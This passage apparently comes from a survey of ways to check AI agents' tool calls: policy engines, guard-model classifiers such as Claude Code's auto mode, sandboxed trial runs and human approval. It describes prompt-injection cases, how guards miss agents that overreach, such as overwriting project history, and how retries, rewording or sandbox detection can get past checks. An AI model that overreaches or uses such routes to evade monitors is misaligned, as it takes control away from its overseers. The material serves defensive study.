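The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". Suppose the agent reads the payroll file, writes a summary of it, and drafts an outside email based on the summary. The first line marks the file as secret. The second line marks the summary because it depends on the file, then marks the email because it depends on the summary. The third line denies the email. Because the second line refers to itself, it can apply the secret label across any number of steps, and rewriting or renaming the data doesn't remove the label.

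The paper's narrower version denies an outside message only if the message depends on both secret data and untrusted input, such as a document from a stranger. An email that sends payroll data to the company's outside accountant would pass if nothing untrusted had influenced the agent. This rule produces fewer false blocks, but it would not stop an agent from sending the payroll file to the wrong person by simple mistake.

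The labels are only as precise as the record of what influenced what. Palumbo and colleagues treat the model as a black box, so an event may depend on anything the same agent did or received earlier. If one agent reads the payroll file and later orders printer paper in the same session, the order could inherit the file's label. Labels separate the two tasks better when different agents with separate memories do them.

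A label can have more than one part. In the policy language of *Tether* (2026), each label combines a confidentiality level with an integrity level, which is either trusted or untrusted. In such systems, mixed data takes the stricter value of each part, so a summary of a secret trusted file and a public untrusted web page becomes secret and untrusted. *Tether* also lets a rule refer to a named set, such as a list of approved network hosts, so a policy could allow secret data to be sent only to those hosts.

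Labels spread easily, so there must be a way to remove them. The company's total wage bill inherits the payroll file's label because it is calculated from that file, but the total may appear in a public annual report. A person or a trusted program must be able to remove the label from the total, and that exception needs as much protection as the file.

Palumbo and colleagues' paper describes FORGE, which an earlier version called PCAS (Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems). According to Uchibeke, PCAS raised policy compliance from 48 to 93 percent across leading models, with no violations in monitored runs. Because compliance was below 100 percent even without violations, the measure probably also required something else, such as finishing the task correctly. The current version reports results on AgentDojo, a widely used test of attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. FORGE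 allowed about as many successful attacks as earlier information-flow systems but completed substantially more tasks.

### Rules written by people

An administrator who writes the rules by hand knows what the organization wants but may not know Datalog or Rego. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a library of templates. A compliance officer would choose one, such as "require approval before this type of action", and fill in the action and the kind of agent.

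A new rule can have surprising effects, especially alongside old ones. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running it in a mode that only logs what it would have blocked. If the shop tried a $100 refund limit this way for a week, it could count the legitimate refunds over $100 before any customer had to wait for one. But the log would not show how agents respond to a refusal, which might include splitting one large refund into two small ones.

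Many organizations already have rules written in ordinary prose. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues compile policy documents into guard code that runs before each agent action, and demonstrate the method on airline customer-service tasks. FORGE can also translate a written instruction into Datalog.

A translation into code can be precise but wrong. "Refunds within 30 days" might mean 30 days from purchase or from delivery, and the code must use one or the other. Because the translation is done in advance, someone can review and correct it once, and the engine then applies the corrected version to every customer.

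### Reusable policies drafted by a model

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draft a policy bundle that an organization can use for many tasks. The model works from descriptions of the tools, examples of legitimate tasks and records of successful attacks. In each round of drafting, it tries to fix rules that blocked legitimate tasks or let an attack through.

The rules refer to a fixed set of records about each proposed call rather than to raw text. These records include, for example, whether the tool sends anything outside and whether an argument came from a trusted source. Each record has a small number of possible values, so a program can analyze all the combinations.

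That program is Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. For example, an administrator might require that no outside message goes to an address taken from untrusted content. Z3 then searches for any combination of records in which the draft rules would allow such a message. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Otherwise, the requirement holds for every possible combination. People review the bundle before deployment.

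The proof covers the rules but not the records they check. Ordinary code fills in some of the records, but a language model fills in those that require reading text, including the record of where an argument came from. If the model wrongly records that the user supplied an attacker's address, the proven rules will allow the message.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a harder test in which agents must often follow legitimate instructions they find during a task. The table shows AgentDyn results for an agent using DeepSeek-v4-pro, with policies from different sources.

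| Origin of the policy | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| Drafted by GPT-5.5 in ten rounds, with human review | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| Drafted by DeepSeek-v4-pro in five rounds, no review | 53.3% | 42.9% | 0.7% |
| Developed for AgentDojo | 10.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% |

The reviewed policy reduced successful attacks from 24 to 2 out of 280, or from 8.6 to 0.7 percent. But it also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed when not under attack, from 46 to 36 out of 60. An operator would accept that loss only if a successful attack were much worse than an unfinished task. With Qwen3.6-flash as the agent, the policy reduced successful attacks from 4.6 to 0.4 percent, and the agent completed as many unattacked tasks as before.

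The second and third rows differ in drafting model, number of rounds and amount of training material as well as in human review, so the table doesn't show how much the reviewers contributed. The drafting model clearly mattered. Under the same automated procedure, policies from Qwen3.6-flash and MiniMax-M2.5 let the agent complete only 28 to 32 percent of the unattacked tasks, with attack success still below 1 percent.

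The last row is the most worrying for anyone hoping to buy a ready-made policy. A bundle developed on one set of tools and tasks stopped every attack on the other set, but also stopped nearly all the work. Even the better rows may overstate how well the policies work, because Zhang and colleagues divided pairs of tasks and attacks between training and testing. A task that helped refine the policy could therefore appear in the test with a different attack.

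On AgentDojo, with a policy developed for that benchmark, ActGov reduced successful attacks to zero for all four agent models. The share of tasks the agents completed when not under attack fell by 4 to 14 percentage points. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, the agent completed 81.6 percent of tasks under Progent, an earlier system that restricts an agent's tools and arguments, and 75.5 percent under ActGov, but Progent let through 0.8 percent of attacks.

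### A new policy for each task

A general assistant may pay a bill and then summarize an inbox. A standing policy has to permit payments for the first task, so an attacker can use that permission during the second. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system developed mainly at Google, avoids this by having a model write a new policy for each request.

The model that writes the policy receives only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It finishes before the agent reads any email or web page, so text hidden in those sources can't influence the initial rules. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", it might write:

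```
list_transactions@history . send_money(
    recipient=PREDICATE(is_past_sender),
    amount=PREDICATE(is_past_amount))
```

The dot means "then", so the agent must read the transactions before it can send money. `@history` stores the result. The two predicates are short Python functions, also written by the model, that look for the recipient and the amount in that result. A simple list of allowed tools that included `send_money` would let the agent send any amount to anyone.

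Even a policy like this one can have small gaps. If Ann sent $20 last week and Bob sent $900, a rule that checks the recipient and the amount separately would let the agent send Ann $900. The rule should check that both values come from the same transaction.

Some requests don't contain enough information for a complete policy. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks on an online to-do list, Sapien first permits only fetching the list, then writes a second policy from what the list contains. An attacker who can edit the list can therefore change what the second policy permits. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has delegated the choice of tasks to whoever controls the list.

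They tested security by assuming an attacker already controlled the agent completely and asking whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal, whereas Zhang and colleagues tried to fool the agent. This test is stricter because a model's ability to ignore the attack does not improve the result. The comparison system writes a list of allowed tools for each task.

| Test | Attacks ruled out, tool list | Attacks ruled out, Sapien |
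|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all 108 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks, and the researchers wrote attacks for it that misuse the tools each task needs. A tool list can do little to stop these attacks, and more than a third of them were still possible with Sapien.

Sapien slightly reduced the number of legitimate tasks that agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents completed 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 tasks than without a policy. On a sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks, four models completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it. ActGov reduced task completion on AgentDojo by more, but the two teams used different agent models and task samples.

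These runs involved no attacker, so they also give some idea of false blocks. On AgentDojo, Sapien denied 54 calls in 388 runs. The agent recovered with a permitted call after only 17 of these denials, and 11 of the 20 tasks that included a denial failed. The full Toolathlon test had more denials, about two per task, but agents got past 84 percent of them within one retry. Some of the denied calls may have been mistakes by the agent.

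Writing the policy took an average of 148 seconds per task on Toolathlon, where the whole task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. On the short AgentDojo tasks, writing the policy took about two thirds of the total time. Once the policy exists, ordinary checks take less than a millisecond each.

A reusable bundle of rules suits an organization whose agent does the same few jobs every day, since people can review the rules once and a solver can test them. Per-task policies seem better for an assistant that might receive any request, but nobody reviews them before they take effect. If the model misunderstands the request, the engine will enforce the wrong policy.

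### Facts that the rules never receive

In the refund policy, the agent supplies the reason code. If a customer with an undamaged lamp persuades the agent to write `damaged_item`, the rule passes because that code is on the approved list. The engine cannot inspect the lamp. The shop could require a photo or a return receipt and add a field recording that it had arrived, but a person or another system would still have to judge the photo.

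The amount is easier to verify because the shop has its own record of what the customer paid. The Passport's rules can't look up that record, so the shop's software would have to add the price to the request. Facts from the organization's own systems are safer than facts from the agent, because an attacker may be able to influence the agent.

A missing fact can cause the rules to allow an action they should block, or block one they should allow. Palumbo and colleagues treat any fact that is neither supplied nor derivable as false. If a rule denies outside messages that contain sensitive data, a message containing the payroll file passes when nobody has labelled the file as sensitive. If a rule denies calls that have no recorded approval, losing the record of an approval blocks a legitimate call. A rule writer can guard against missing labels by treating every unlabelled file as sensitive,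 but this blocks more legitimate messages.

Even correct facts may be in the wrong form for a rule. One of Sapien's generated rules checked for "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, while the hotel was listed in the database as "London Luxury". A person would know these were the same place, but the rule compared the strings, which differed. Categories can cause similar errors, as when an address at the company's own domain looks internal but belongs to a mailing list with outside members.

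Some policies depend on what the content means, which no field records. Most of the attacks that remained possible under Sapien used a permitted tool to deliver bad content, such as an interview summary that turned a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The file name and location were correct, and only the text was false. A rule can have a model judge the content and use its answer as another fact. Sapien does this for some checks, but an attacker may be able to fool the model too, so Tiffany and colleagues assumed in their security test that all of those checks would pass.

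## Deciding by guard model or by a person

Suppose a customer writes "Where is my lamp?" and the shop's agent proposes a $60 refund. The proposal passes every rule in the refund policy because the amount is under the limit and the reason code is on the list. But the customer never asked for a refund, and a policy engine can't detect that by comparing fields. A guard model or a person can compare the proposal with the customer's message.

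Many instructions people write for agents depend on meaning in this way. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security instructions in CLAUDE.md files, which developers use to tell Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, how to behave in their projects. An automated classifier found a matching built-in permission control for only 16.6 percent of the instructions, and labels from human annotators suggest that the true share is lower. A permission rule can block a command or a folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" because it doesn't inspect file contents.

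### Google's semantic governance policies

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview in November 2026, use a language model to judge each tool call before it runs. According to Google Cloud, a gateway intercepts every response from the agent's model before the agent receives it. The judging model then receives the user's current request, the company's rules, the list of available tools, the chat history and the proposed calls. Google calls this component a policy engine, but it has a language model interpret the rules as written for each decision instead of turning them into code.

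The judge approves a call only if it matches what the user asked for and complies with the company's rules. The user-intent check is on by default and works even if the company has written no rules. The rules are in plain English, and an administrator can apply each one to all of an agent's tools or to a single tool.

If a call fails the check, the engine replaces the model's response with a denial message that includes a reason. The agent never receives the call and so cannot run it, but it can use the reason to explain the refusal to the user.

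Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* reports Google's example of a finance team's agent, which can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its only policy is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses at the company's own domain until the earnings release. The judge decides three proposed calls:

- An email to the company's controller passes.
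- An email to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail account, breaks the policy, so the judge denies it.
- The agent reads a planning document with hidden text that tells it to delete the drafts in a Forecasts folder. The judge denies the deletion because the user did not ask for it.

An ordinary rule could check the address in the second case, but it would need a reliable label to identify the email's contents as unreleased results. The judge can work that out from the text. It still needs the date of the earnings release, and Google advises companies to put such facts in the agent's instructions. If the company postponed the release and nobody updated the date, the judge might allow the results out early.

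Google warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model, and recommends testing the policies in "dry run" mode before letting them block anything. The judge does not evaluate streamed responses, so a developer who turns on streaming to make an agent feel faster could switch off the check by accident. Google gives no rates of false blocks or missed violations.

Some of Google's other examples, such as a rule that denies refunds above $75, don't need a language model. It would be safer to keep the limit in written rules and use the judge to assess the customer's intent.

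*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) used models to extract security rules from existing design documents and turn them into prompts for a judging model. The best extractor, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3 percent of the rules that security engineers had identified for a human-resources application and 19.4 percent of those for a security team's application. With prompts that engineers had reviewed, GPT-4o judged 68 to 73 percent of the test inputs and outputs correctly. These are small tests of older models, but they show that a judge can fail because it misapplies a rule or because its prompt omits one.

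### Safiron and the check on a whole plan

Google's engine checks calls as the model proposes them. *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents Safiron, a guard model that checks an agent's complete plan before the first step runs. Checking the whole plan can reveal steps that look ordinary individually but are harmful in combination. This approach requires an agent that makes a plan and keeps to it.

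Risky plans are rare in practice, so the researchers generated them. One language model wrote a harmless plan, and another inserted a risk by changing one step, replacing several steps, redirecting the plan toward a new goal, or adding a harmful detour before returning to the original last step. The researchers trained Safiron, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 20,000 such examples. In the final stage of training, it received 1 point for recognizing a harmless plan, 1 for detecting a risky plan and naming the right type of risk, and 0.5 for detecting a risky plan but naming the wrong type.

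The mix of training examples mattered more than their number. When the ratio of harmless to risky plans changed from 3:1 to 1:4, the share of risky plans caught rose by 15 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 10,000 examples often raised that share by only 2 to 5 points.

The team's test, Pre-Exec Bench, has 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans, each approved by three human reviewers. Huang and colleagues report overall accuracy and the share of risky plans caught (which they call "precision"), and we can calculate the false-block rate from those. Safiron's accuracy was 94.9 percent, or about 1,587 correct answers. It caught 97.3 percent of the risky plans, or about 653. The other roughly 934 correct answers were for harmless plans, so it wrongly flagged about 67 of the 1,001. The same calculation gives the rest of this table.

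| Guard | Risky plans missed | Harmless plans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 31.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.7% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 95.4% |

GPT-5 missed almost nothing because it flagged almost everything.

Safiron's lead probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere. It had trained on plans with the same four kinds of inserted risk as the benchmark, while the general models had only a prompt. Huang and colleagues say they kept the benchmark out of training, but one filter they tried on the training data had learned from reviewers' decisions about which benchmark plans to keep. Safiron also named the right type of risk for only 64.6 percent of the risky plans it caught, which would matter to anyone acting on its explanation.

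### Claude Code's auto mode

The best-documented guard model in everyday use approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most of the permission requests users would otherwise have to answer. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode was the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check, as do any tools that the user's own narrow rules allow. Edits to files inside the project also run unchecked, because the developer can review and reverse them later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier.

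The classifier works in two stages. A model first gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to err toward blocking. If the answer is yes, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. Most actions pass the first stage, so Anthropic runs the longer reasoning only on the few that don't.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. This keeps the agent's arguments and instructions hidden in web pages from influencing the classifier's decision. But if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't check whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up.

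Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. It measured missed violations on 52 real cases where Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

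The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false blocks but more than doubles the misses. The 17 percent figure is about 9 cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

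In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode with requests that were deliberately vague about how much the agent should change. It missed 81.0 percent of the actions that went too far. The classifier does not check edits to project files, which made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something. On the other 160, it missed 70.3 percent of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 31.9 percent of those it should have allowed. Ji and colleagues say that these figures reflect a different workload and do not contradict Anthropic's. The figures do show that a published error rate may be a poor guide to the rate an operator will see if its users write vague requests.

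Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company, fell from 12 to 7 percent. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with hidden instructions, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, the attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time against Anthropic's latest models even with auto mode off, so the test shows little about the classifier. Willison (2026), a blogger who had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security that year, wrote that he would like "more independent confirmation".

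### Commands that hide their effects

A guard model can judge only what it receives. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a standard pair of commands. What `clean` deletes depends on a separate file, the Makefile. The same command, proposed for the same request, deletes only the build folder in one project but the source code and its entire history in another.

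The Caper system first runs the agent's command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access. It records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and what it tried to send. A language model then receives a short report of these effects along with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the project and tells the agent why.

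Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 coding tasks from an existing benchmark, SABER, and on 102 tasks of their own in which a harmless-looking tool deletes or overwrites a file. Each of those 102 tasks has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a tool that really is harmless.

| Approver | SABER tasks harmed | Hidden-harm tasks harmed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
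| CARE (rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier, so the auto mode row doesn't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. The comparison of designs is still fair, because Caper's approver used the same model.

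Caper's approver could tell hidden-harm tasks from their safe twins only when it saw the observed effects, so stricter judgement would not have solved the problem. Without the report of effects, it allowed harm in 17.6 percent of the hidden-harm tasks and blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins. When the model had to predict the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9 percent, but the approver still blocked 61.8 percent of the twins.

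The method works for files because Caper can restore them. It would not work for a refund, since a trial run would send the money. A malicious script might also detect that it is running in an isolated copy and do no harm until it runs in the original. Neither set of tasks included such a script.

### How small error rates add up

The chance of a false block grows with the number of calls in a task, as it does with the number of frames in a video, and an agent may make a hundred calls in one task. If a guard wrongly blocks 1 percent of permitted calls and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 100 permitted calls is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. At auto mode's reported rate of 0.4 percent, the chance is about 33 percent.

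Real errors are probably not independent. If a guard misclassifies the name of a company's test server, it may block every command that mentions the server. In an extreme case, the guard could wrongly block every call in one session out of a hundred and none in the others. The average false-block rate per call would still be 1 percent, but the affected sessions would be useless. An operator should therefore measure the share of whole tasks that a guard disrupts as well as the rate per call.

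The harm from a false block depends on whether the agent can continue. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) ends the run, so one false block makes the task fail. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guard that labels a rejected action "unrelated" or "unsafe" and tells the agent why, so that it can propose something else. Claude Code also returns a reason and lets the agent continue, so a false block usually leads to one retry.

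Retries help attackers too. If a guard misses 17 percent of bad actions and each attempt is independent, an agent has a 43 percent chance of getting at least one through in three attempts and a 98 percent chance in 20. These figures are likely too high, because the same guard will probably give similar answers to similar calls, but the variable verdicts that Google warns about would help the attacker.

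Claude Code limits this by stopping the agent and asking the user after three denials in a row, or 20 in a session. If errors were independent and occurred 0.4 percent of the time, a given run of three permitted calls would be blocked entirely about once in 16 million times. A harmless session that reaches the limit has almost certainly hit a repeated misunderstanding, which a person can clear up.

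### Pausing for a person

Escalation can also be routine. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, the documentation for a beta feature of the software-development platform, gives administrators three modes for each tool:

- *Always Allow* runs the tool without asking.
- *Always Ask* pauses the agent and shows the user a card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it.
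- *Always Deny* hides the tool from the agent.

By default, read-only tools are allowed, while tools that write or delete require approval. But according to the same page, a tool with no configured rule "defaults to Always Allow". These statements seem to conflict, so an administrator should set rules for important tools explicitly.

If the user approves the action, the tool runs and the agent continues. If the user rejects it, the agent receives a rejection signal and may try another approach or stop.

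GitLab decides by tool, but an agent that writes code can put several tool calls in one program. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026) describe an approval step for IBM's CUGA agent that scans the finished code for sensitive tools before it runs. If the scan finds one, the agent waits until someone approves. In their demonstration, a user asks CUGA to "delete every contact in CRM", the company's customer database, and an earlier filter blocks the request. They then suppose that an attacker gets past the filter by rewording the request. In that case, the agent writes code to delete a database, and the approval step pauses it before any of the code runs. An administrator can configure automatic approval, which removes this protection. The paper measures how often the agent completes its tasks, but not how well people decide when it pauses.

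A reviewer may want to change an action instead of refusing it, for example by lowering a $180 refund to $100. GitLab's card has no button for this. A system that allows edits should recheck the edited action as a new call, since a person can mistype an amount or an address. It should also tell the agent what changed, or the agent may email the customer that $180 is on its way.

If nobody answers within a time limit, a fail-closed system refuses the action, and the agent can then report that the task is unfinished. When Claude Code runs without a user interface and reaches its limit on denials, it ends the process because it has nobody to ask. If an answer arrives hours later, the system should check the facts again before acting. For example, a customer may already have received a refund by another route.

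### What the reviewer should see

The description on an approval card can omit effects that the reviewer needs to know about. "Run the build" accurately summarizes `make clean && make` in both of the projects that Wu and colleagues describe, but in one of them the command deletes the source code. Seeing the full command would not help the reviewer much either, but seeing a list of the files it would delete would help.

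For a refund, the card should show the amount, the recipient, the original purchase and the customer's own words, all taken from the shop's records and the checked call. If the agent writes the summary, it can mislead the reviewer, just as its explanations could mislead Anthropic's classifier.

But more information is not always better. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent retry a rejected call. If the retries run out, the system alerts a person and sends them the complete interaction history with all the earlier feedback. An engineer investigating a failure might want all of that, but someone with 40 other requests to answer probably won't read it. Caper's approving model also did better with less information. Harm on the hidden-harm tasks was 1.0 percent when the model received only the command and the report of effects, compared with 7.8 percent when it also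 received the full conversation.

### Approval fatigue

People who get many requests tend to approve them by habit. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents, so they do object when a question seems worth their attention. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, which avoids the prompts altogether.

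Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 testers hired through a research company to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. The testers rejected the command 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17 percent when they saw the command early in a session and about 5 percent when they had already answered 50 or more prompts.

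The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. The testers' catch rate may therefore be lower than that of ordinary users. These factors are less likely to explain why the rate fell during a session, since the same kind of tester saw the early and late prompts.

The results also suggest that a tired reviewer catches little that a guard misses. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. A reviewer who saw only a few doubtful commands might do better, but the study didn't test that.

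### Choosing between rules, guard models and people

| | Written rules | Guard model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same answer for the same call and facts | Answers can vary | Varies with attention and workload |
| Time per decision | Milliseconds | About 3 seconds for Caper's approver | Seconds to hours |
| Cost | Expert time to write the rules, then almost nothing | About 2 cents per coding task for Caper | Wages and interrupted work |
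| Best suited to | Amounts, recipients, permissions, order of steps | Whether a call fits the request, what a text means | Exceptions, serious consequences, facts outside the system |

A person can do things that a guard model can't, such as phone the customer or decide that a loyal customer deserves an exception. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though people missed most of the dangerous commands in its own study. The recommendation is consistent with that result if the reviewer gets few requests and has time to investigate each one.

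The shop could have the policy engine refuse any refund above $500, a guard model refuse refunds that the customer hadn't asked for, and a person decide the remaining refunds above $100. If the agent proposed 1,000 refunds a day and 30 reached the reviewer, the reviewer could spend two minutes on each, enough to open the order and look at the photo of the broken lamp, and finish in an hour. If all 1,000 went to the same reviewer, they would have less than 30 seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

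## Screen clicks and other actions that depend on what is seen

Suppose the shop's agent has written the refund email to Maria in an ordinary webmail page and now proposes this action:

```
click(x=812, y=440)
```

The effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. A click at a given point saves the draft if the "Save draft" button is there, and emails the customer if the "Send" button is. The description of the click has a canonical form and a hash like any other tool call, but a policy engine that receives only two coordinates can't apply a rule about outgoing email. The checker therefore needs the screen as well as the action description.

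An agent of this kind repeatedly takes a screenshot, uses a model to choose the next action from it, and sends the click to the computer. The model may misread the screen and click "Send" instead of "Save draft", so the target needs an independent check. Even if the model reads the screen correctly, the page may rearrange itself before the click arrives, so the screen needs to be checked again just before the click.

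### Finding the control under the click

The checker can start by looking up which control lies at the coordinates. Browsers and operating systems keep an *accessibility tree*, a structured list of what is on the screen, originally for screen readers and similar aids. It gives the role, name, value and state of each control. With that information, the checker could pass the policy engine a more useful description:

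```json
{
  "action": "click",
  "window": "Draft to maria@example.com",
  "role": "button",
  "name": "Send"
}
```

An ordinary rule can now hold the click until a person approves it. The agent can also name the control instead of giving coordinates. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HCU, an interface that lets an agent combine code, the accessibility tree and screenshots.

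The accessibility tree can be incomplete, because each application decides what to put in it and custom-drawn content may not appear at all. In one recorded task, the agent typed a value into a field of an image editor, but the tree did not show the new value, so the agent had to take a screenshot to confirm it. The names of elements in the tree can also be vague. A button called "Confirm" might confirm a newsletter subscription or delete an account.

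For websites, the checker can inspect the web request that a click produces. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a system called ceLLMate that does this, on the grounds that any change to a site must eventually reach its servers as a request. Clicking "Send" would normally produce a request containing the recipient and the text, so a rule could check that request much as it would a tool call. But somebody has to work out what each site's requests mean, and the method doesn't cover desktop programs that work offline.

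### When the agent misreads the screen

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, check each click with a small guard model that runs outside the agent. (A "confused deputy" is an old security term for a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority.) The guard receives the screenshot, the coordinates and the agent's stated reason for the click. It classifies the picture and the reason separately:

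1. It cuts out a square of 100 by 100 pixels around the click and compares it with example pictures of restricted and permitted buttons.
2. It compares the stated reason with example descriptions, such as "reset all user credentials and passwords" on the restricted side and "save the current document to disk" on the permitted side.

To compare two items, the guard converts each into a list of numbers and calculates their cosine similarity, which is higher when the lists point in more nearly the same direction. An item counts as restricted if its closest restricted example is more similar than its closest permitted one:

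max sim(*x*, *r*) > max sim(*x*, *p*)

Here *x* is the picture or the reason, *r* ranges over the restricted examples, and *p* over the permitted ones. The guard blocks the click if either the picture or the reason counts as restricted.

The main test used 260 real screenshots from 26 professional applications. For each screenshot, Liu and colleagues simulated one correct click and three wrong ones, making 1,040 cases. The best version of the guard caught 87.4 percent of the wrong clicks and wrongly blocked 11.2 percent of the correct ones. The picture check alone caught 83.1 percent of the wrong clicks and blocked the same share of correct ones. A check took about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

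An 11.2 percent false-block rate is high for a check that runs at every click. If the errors were independent, a task with 20 correct clicks would have about a 91 percent chance of being falsely blocked at least once. The test may also be easier than real use. The paper's account of the errors suggests that at least some of the simulated wrong clicks landed on random parts of the screen, whereas a real misreading may well hit a similar-looking button next to the right one.

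In a smaller test with 13 scenarios, the guard blocked all seven harmful clicks and two of the six safe ones. Only one of the seven harmful clicks was a misreading, where the agent clicked "Install Now" instead of "Cancel". The guard caught the other six because it classified the buttons themselves as dangerous. Both false blocks were legitimate uses of buttons that can also do harm, one to send a message and one to delete a file at the user's request. Such a button looks the same whether its use is harmful or legitimate, so better example pictures wouldn't help.

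Checking the agent's stated reason is supposed to help with such buttons. Liu and colleagues tested 20 scenarios with identical grey buttons, half of them dangerous. The picture check caught none of the dangerous clicks, while the reason check caught all ten and blocked no safe ones. But the reasons given for the dangerous clicks were explicit, such as "Sending stolen API keys to external server". An agent that had misread the screen would give an innocent reason, and one deceived by an attacker might too.

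The guard would probably allow the click on Maria's email because it judges the picture and the reason for the click separately and doesn't check whether they match. A grey "Send" button looks harmless, and "saving the draft" is a harmless reason. A checker that looked up the button's name in the accessibility tree could compare "Send" with "saving the draft" and find the error.

The guard also needs a trustworthy screenshot. Liu and colleagues point out that compromised software between the display and the model could alter the screenshot the model receives. If the guard used the same screenshot, it would classify the wrong button. The guard should therefore take its own screenshot, outside the agent's software.

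### Hiding misleading content from the model

Some misreadings are caused by content planted on the page for that purpose. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on CaMeL-CUA, an earlier system in which a model fixes the whole plan before untrusted content can influence it. The plan was to upvote a particular post on a discussion site. Misleading content on the page led the component that locates buttons to return the position of another post's downvote button, and the agent clicked it in 4 of 5 runs. A check on the plan alone would not have caught this, because the plan was still correct.

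Their own system, Secure-CUA, keeps such content away from the models that choose and locate actions. Suppose a shopkeeper asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. At each step, the system does the following:

1. Software covers the untrusted parts of the page, such as the review and any advertisements, with labelled placeholders.
2. A model writes a short program for the next action, using only the user's instruction, the uncovered parts and a record of earlier steps. In this case the program is to fetch the review and type it into Description.
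3. A separate model reads the review and returns its text, which the program can use only as the text to type.
4. Another model finds the Description field on the covered screenshot and returns its coordinates.
5. The system looks up the control at those coordinates and checks that the agent may use it and that it suits the action. For typing, the control must be an editable field.
6. The system sends the click and the text.

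If the review contains the sentence "paste this into the Title field instead", the agent types that sentence into the Description field with the rest of the review. If any check fails, the system sends no input and the agent tries again with a new program.

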